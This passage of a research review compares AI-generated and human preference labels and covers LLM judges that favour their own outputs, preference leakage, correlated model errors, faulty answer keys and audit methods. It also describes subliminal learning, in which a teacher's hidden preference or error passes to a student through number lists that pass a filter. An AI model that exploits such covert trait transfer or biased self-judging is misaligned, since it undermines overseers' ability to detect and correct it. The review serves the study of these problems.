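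Crowdworkers compared the resulting assistants and found the one trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two sets of labels rewarded different things. In the earlier human labels, crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests. In the new test, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive reply if both were equally harmless. This put the assistant trained on human labels at a disadvantage, and human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. The experiment does show that written principles let developers change the goal without collecting all the labels again.

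### A comparison that people judged

Lee and colleagues kept the goal the same but changed the source of the labels. Their three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The human labels came from existing collections of tens of thousands of pairs of answers, with one annotator's choice for each pair. Google's PaLM 2 Large produced the AI labels by choosing between the answers in the same pairs. The assistants were much smaller PaLM 2 models.

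People then ranked answers from the two trained assistants and from a baseline that had no preference training. The table shows how often these raters preferred the first model named in each row. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length, because the trained assistants wrote longer answers and length can sway raters.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
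| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

AI and human labels tied on both tasks. For harmlessness, people rated each reply separately and judged 88% of replies harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% for the baseline.

Because people gave the final ratings, the result can't come from a model's bias toward text like its own. The comparison also used the same pairs for both kinds of label, but it wasn't perfectly controlled. The AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, so they carried more information than a single choice, as soft labels do in distillation. The researchers also used a language model to help decide which version of each assistant to show to people.

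The AI labels also relied on human help, because the researchers tried up to 11 prompts per task and used the one whose labels agreed best with human labels. With the best prompt for summaries, agreement was 78%, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% between human annotators. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers measured the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and those are probably easier.

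Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpful replies, but the assistants trained with them performed equally well. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on AI labels was slightly less accurate (69.7% against 72.1%), but the assistant trained with it did much better. A reward model's agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how people will rate the trained assistant.

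Even poor labels improved the assistant. When a model as small as the assistant labelled the summaries, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position, first or second, after the researchers swapped the two summaries. They averaged its probabilities over both orders, which cancels much of that bias, and people preferred the assistant trained on these labels to the baseline 68% of the time.

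For helpful replies, the researchers also had the starting model score its own answers during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time. This looks like elicitation, since the model could apparently recognise better replies than it usually wrote.

### A strong judge after a weak teacher

Before preference training, an assistant usually learns to copy demonstrations, which are example answers written by people or another model. If the demonstrations are poor, preference training has more to improve. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that this explains nearly all of the gains from AI feedback in popular open models, because GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 then chose between answers.

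They tested this with about 46,000 user requests and several pretrained models. In the usual procedure, a model copied GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests. For each remaining request, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained. This raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

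The researchers then skipped the preference labels and trained the models to copy GPT-4's answers to all the requests. This worked at least as well as the usual procedure for every model. For Mistral 7B, GPT-4's preferences had added 14.4 points to its score with GPT-3.5's demonstrations, while GPT-4's demonstrations added at least about 20.

In the control experiment, GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preference labels. Adding the preference labels gave little or no improvement over training on the demonstrations alone. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in both roles.

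A simplified example suggests why copying a teacher's answers can work better than learning from preferences. The researchers imagined 100 possible answers ranked by quality, with a teacher's answers centred around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Training the student on preferences between its own answers improved it, but few of those answers were excellent, so the labels had little to reinforce. Training it to copy the teacher gave a higher average quality.

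This can't be the full explanation, because in the main experiments one answer in each pair came from the teacher. The source of the answers also mattered less than which model learned from them. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% with preferences involving its own answers and 68.5% with preferences involving answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

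Sharma and colleagues compared two uses of a strong model and didn't test human preference labels. They warn against applying the result to human feedback, since people may find it much easier to choose a good answer than to write one. The confound also can't explain the tie in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the assistants for each task started from the same baseline. It may explain some of the assistants' lead over that baseline on summaries. The baseline had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the summaries from the assistant trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Training the baseline on better summaries might have achieved part of the same gain.

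### Models that favour their own writing

According to the 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first used language models to replace human preference labels and later to grade tests as well. This is a problem if a model gives its own text higher marks than it deserves, which researchers call self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by a person or another model, without being told who wrote them. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

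Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6. If the two judges had the same standards, these probabilities would add up to 1. They add up to 1.3, so at least one judge must be favouring its own summaries. The researchers found totals above 1 for every pair of models.

All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Some of that preference may be deserved, but the researchers didn't have people rate the summaries, so we can't tell how much. The totals above 1 are better evidence of bias because real differences in quality would raise one model's value and lower the other's.

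The models could often recognise their own summaries, too. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers also tested false author labels. In one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but the labels had no clear effect in the other collection or on Llama 2.

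### Preference leakage

A judge can be biased even if it didn't write the answers. If GPT-4o writes a student model's training data, the student picks up some of GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o may then give it higher marks for that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They say it can also occur when the judge and the model that wrote the data belong to the same family, or when one learned from the other.

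They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against each other. For students *i* and *j*, which learned from models *i* and *j*, the leakage score is

½ · [(W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j)]

W(i, i) is student *i*'s win rate according to its own teacher, and M(i) is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give it. If each teacher favors its own student, GPT-4o might give its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average for GPT-4o's student is then 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10/50, or 20%. The excess for Gemini's student is also 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

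| Student | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the students were equally good on average, the largest score, 37.1%, would mean that a student wins about 69% of the time with its own teacher as judge and about 31% with the other judge, a gap large enough to reverse a ranking.

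All the large scores involve Gemini, and the scores for GPT-4o and Llama are close to zero. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could both be unbiased, or they could both favour the same style. Without human ratings, the score also can't show which judge is closer to what people want.

Leakage was worse for smaller student models and grew with the share of training data that came from the related model. It was strongest on subjective questions, where developers most need preference labels.

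The same problem could affect Sharma and colleagues' results, since GPT-4 graded the models that had copied GPT-4's answers. Training on GPT-4's preferences also had an advantage, because GPT-4 gave the final grades using the same instructions it had followed when labeling preferences. An unrelated judge or human raters could show how much each method gained from being graded by GPT-4. The assistant trained on labels chosen for internal coherence needs a similar check, since Anthropic's own reward models graded it.

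### Cost, consistency and expertise

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a label from a human annotator. At those rates, $1,000 buys about 16,700 AI labels or 1,500 human ones. Their experiment used the same pairs for both methods, so a comparison at equal cost could favour AI labels more.

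People can also label carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users, but assumes that some choose at random and keeps only the labels from users who seem attentive. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that, for both human and AI annotators, rating two answers separately and choosing between them directly gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons.

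*TaP* (2025) compared human and model judgments on 300 pairs of answers. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and models agreed with people at about the same rate or better, up to 90.33%, so a model could predict one person's choice about as well as another person could. Models agreed with each other more often than people did, over 90% of the time. If two models each differed from people on a random 20% of pairs, independently of each other, they would agree only about 68% of the time, so the models probably differ from people on many of the same pairs.

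Consistent labels are easy for a reward model to learn, but if they share a bias, collecting more of them won't remove it. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work that uses a small set of good human labels to correct large numbers of biased AI ones. Mixing the two may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to write summaries using both kinds of label, people preferred its summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when only human labels were used, though this difference could be due to chance.

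The evidence is weakest where labels require expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that its human annotators weren't experts in every kind of mathematics and programming problem, and describes language models with tools as the only practical alternative to paying for experts. For medicine and law, Lee and colleagues still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard. Their experiment involved no experts, so their finding that AI labels did as well as human ones doesn't extend to those fields.

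Better instructions could also improve the human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models improved substantially when trained on verified labels collected under clear guidelines, although annotators still disagreed about some answers for which no preference is universal. The wording of the question matters too. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of the gap between AI preferences and what real users engage with, 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from a discussion platform. They answered separate questions about which answer seemed more human and which they would endorse, so that a liking for a familiar style would be easier to distinguish from a judgement of the answer.

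## Errors shared by teacher, student and test

Preference leakage is one way a test can favour a student that shares its biases. This can also happen on questions with definite right answers if the answer key contains mistakes. On the affected questions, a student that makes the same mistakes as the key scores higher than one that answers correctly.

### How a test can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 80 of them. Student A learned from a teacher with errors similar to the key's, perhaps because the same model helped write both sets of labels. A is actually wrong on 100 questions. On 60 of these it gives the same wrong answer as the key, and on the other 40 the key is right. Student B is actually wrong on 80 questions, and the key is right on all of them.

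| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, marked right | 880 | 840 |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 40 | 80 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Score on the test | 94% | 84% |

A leads by ten points when it should trail by two. For yes-or-no questions, the score is

score = *a* + 2*s* − *k*

where *a* is the student's true accuracy, *s* is the share of all questions on which it repeats the key's mistake, and *k* is the share on which the key is wrong. For A this gives 90 + 12 − 8 = 94, and for B it gives 92 + 0 − 8 = 84. Since *s* can be anything from zero to *k*, a key with 8% wrong answers can shift the gap between two students by up to 16 points.

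Wrong answers in the key do much less harm if they are unrelated to the students' mistakes. A would then repeat about 8 of the key's 80 mistakes and B about 6, for scores of 83.6% and 85.3%. Both scores are too low, but B is still ahead. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of programs, simulates this case. Randomly corrupting 15% of the labels typically moved the gap between two models by only 0.57 points, because both models are scored against the same wrong labels. If each model had its own set of wrong labels, the gap would typically have moved by 1.52 points.

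### What corrected answer keys changed

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found label errors in ten widely used datasets and compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet. On the subset of photographs with corrected labels, the models' ranking differed drastically from their ranking under the original labels. Removing the mislabeled photographs from the full test left the ranking unchanged, at least when a model got credit for having the right class among its top five guesses. The results differ because every original label in the corrected subset was wrong, while only a small share of the labels in the full test were.

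Wrong labels are more common in tests made of photographs that earlier models failed to recognise, because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied one such test, ImageNet-Hard. When the researchers accepted additional correct answers for part of the test, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which the answer key listed no correct answer.

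That model had also benefited from mistakes in the answer key. Under corrected labels, it gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right, because it had named things that weren't in the picture. The gains cover about 10 of every 100 images and the losses about 8, so they nearly cancel. A small change in the total score can therefore hide a large number of wrong labels.

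Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking less than their scores. The rank correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, so roughly one pair of models in twenty switched order. But one broader conclusion reversed. Under the original labels, a group of 22 models that learn from images and text did 3.7 points worse on the hard photographs than their scores on an ordinary test would predict, but under the corrected labels they did 2.1 points better than predicted.

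### Why agreement can't settle the truth

Comparing models with each other, without new labels, cannot in general reveal the errors they share. Suppose ten models examine photographs of a certain kind of mole and all classify them as harmless. The moles may be harmless, or they may be cancerous and all ten models may have learned the same mistake. The photographs and the models' outputs are identical in both cases, so every vote, confidence score and measure of coherence is identical too. A method that relies only on these must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A biopsy would settle the question, because its result depends on the mole and not on the models.

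The argument also sets a minimum error. If the correct answers in the two possible worlds differ on a share *d* of the questions, any such method gets each of those questions wrong in at least one world, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least *d*. If *d* is 10%, the method must be wrong on at least 5% of all questions in at least one world. KataGo's self-play had a similar problem, since both players shared a blind spot that only an outside opponent exposed.

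One could reply that the second world is much less likely, because models that learn from real data tend to agree on correct answers, while unrelated mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose three models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. All three would choose the right answer 51.2% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.09% of the time, so fewer than one in 500 unanimous answers would be wrong.

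This reply holds when errors are independent, and it helps explain why voting and coherence often work. But if the three models always make the same mistakes, one unanimous answer in five is wrong, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. Scale may reduce the number of mistakes without making the remaining ones more independent. Coherence can also favour a feature other than truth, such as the political leaning that several label-free methods picked up.

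The reply also depends on knowing how often the answers that models agree on are true. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers, but that measurement is an outside check. Applying the result to questions nobody can answer assumes that the models' errors are no more alike on those questions than on the ones with known answers.

### Evidence that models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points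 in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

They then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the key. Like the faulty key in the worked example, the judges scored less accurate models too high and more accurate models too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity measure that allows for accuracy:

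κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each answers according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what it would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of them. If the two models actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

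The researchers repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where their answers were already similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still evidence that a student learns more from a supervisor with different knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right and a copy of the student trained on gold labels got wrong, the weak-to-strong student was right 42% of the time, and elicitation can't explain those correct answers.

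Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even among models from different developers. They found only correlations on multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't show that making models less similar would improve training.

Later studies have mostly found the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges provide only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better when each vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when the test allowed for the correlation. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

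*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit the accuracy of a vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Identifying the best model required the answer key, so this doesn't show that someone without the key would have done better by trusting one model.

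Some measures exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

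*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, the questions and the models in the comparison. Suppose two models answer every question in the easy half of a test correctly and 60% of the hard half, with independent errors. They are both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, while a baseline that uses only their overall accuracy of 80% predicts 68%. The difference comes entirely from some questions being harder. Accounting for difficulty matters when explaining why models err alike, but less when deciding whether to trust a vote. If a question misleads most models, the vote will probably be wrong whether or not they share training data.

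### Subliminal learning

Models can also come to share traits through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers.
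2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had a preference for cats and the student trained on 25,800 lists. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when training used a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction.

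Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a related result, and the main idea fits in two lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs that the student imitates depend on the weights. At the start, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

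δ = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

δ · Δ = η · |JΔ|²

which is never negative. In plain words, a student that imitates the teacher on any data at all moves towards the teacher or sideways, but not away. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's step can't make the trait weaker. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights can then have a different effect on each.

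The theorem covers only the first small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then imitated only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing gives 10%. Its training steps pointed in the direction that improves digit recognition 78% of the time, though only very slightly. When the researchers removed that part of each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before.

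A systematic error can sometimes spread in the same way as a harmless animal preference. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks on digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting weights learned to imitate only the teacher's outputs for digits. One narrow student network made the same mistake about 41% as often as its teacher, while two convolutional students hardly made it. Transfer also weakened when the teacher's weights moved too far from the shared starting point.

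Starting from the same model as the teacher helps a student pick up the teacher's preference, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. With small Pythia language models, 97% of students that started from the same model as the teacher met this standard, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% met it, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, starting from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

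Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found instead that the smallest adapters worked best, and that larger adapters and training all the weights needed more data. Nief and colleagues also found that one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% without that prompt, close to the 9% before training. A test in a different setting from training can therefore miss a trait that the student has acquired.

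### Checks, and what each can miss

The most direct check is to collect fresh labels from experts who can't see the answer key or the models' answers. Two students' true ranking depends only on the questions where their answers differ. In the worked example, there are at most 180 such questions, so experts could find out that B is better by labelling less than a fifth of the test.

Labelling only the questions on which models disagree would miss every error they share. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. Experts who checked a random sample of the questions on which models agree would quickly find a problem that common, though they could miss a rare one. If they check 300 of 9,000 such questions and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below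 1%, but there could still be up to 90 mistakes, and they could all concern the same accent or disease. Experts can also share the models' misconceptions, especially if the models learned from text written by the same profession.

AI judges are a poor substitute for this check. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found on ImageNet-Hard, and nearly all of those found on another test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places. Some of those apparent errors may come from human raters who followed unwritten conventions or disagreed with each other, so we can't always tell from a human label whether the judge or the human is wrong.

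Another check is to train the student again with a teacher from a different model family. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a case where this worked. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts. The student kept the Gemini family's habit of doubting that the year was 2026 when another Gemini model wrote the answers, but largely lost it when models from other families wrote them. Replacing just Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts that involved dates removed the habit, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The researchers consider subliminal learning an unlikely cause, because the two Gemini models had different starting weights.

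Switching to a teacher from another model family can remove tendencies specific to the first family, but not the mistakes that most families share. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer accounted for only a small part of the agreement they measured. If the result changes with the new teacher, something about the first teacher mattered, but an unchanged result doesn't show that the labels are right.

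Reporting results by subgroup can reveal errors that an average hides, such as errors on speakers with particular accents. But it doesn't help if the key is wrong for the whole subgroup. If the 80 questions with wrong keys in the worked example were all about one disease, A would score 75% on that disease with a true accuracy of 25%, while B, the better student, would score zero with a true accuracy of 100% and look dangerous. Someone also has to think of the right subgroup in advance and find enough examples of it.

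Finally, experimenters can plant a systematic error. For example, they might relabel every beagle in part of the training data as a basset hound, then measure how often the student copies the mistake and whether their other checks detect it. Because they know the rule, they can count the copied mistakes exactly. They can also plant wrong answers in the test key to estimate what share of wrong labels an audit finds.

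Planted errors may be easier or harder to learn than natural ones. Burns and colleagues' students learned a rule based on question length much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. An audit's success rate may not carry over either, since the AI judges' results were uneven across the two photograph tests. The most useful planted errors are probably copies of mistakes that experts have already found in the same kind of data, but these can't represent a misconception that nobody has noticed.
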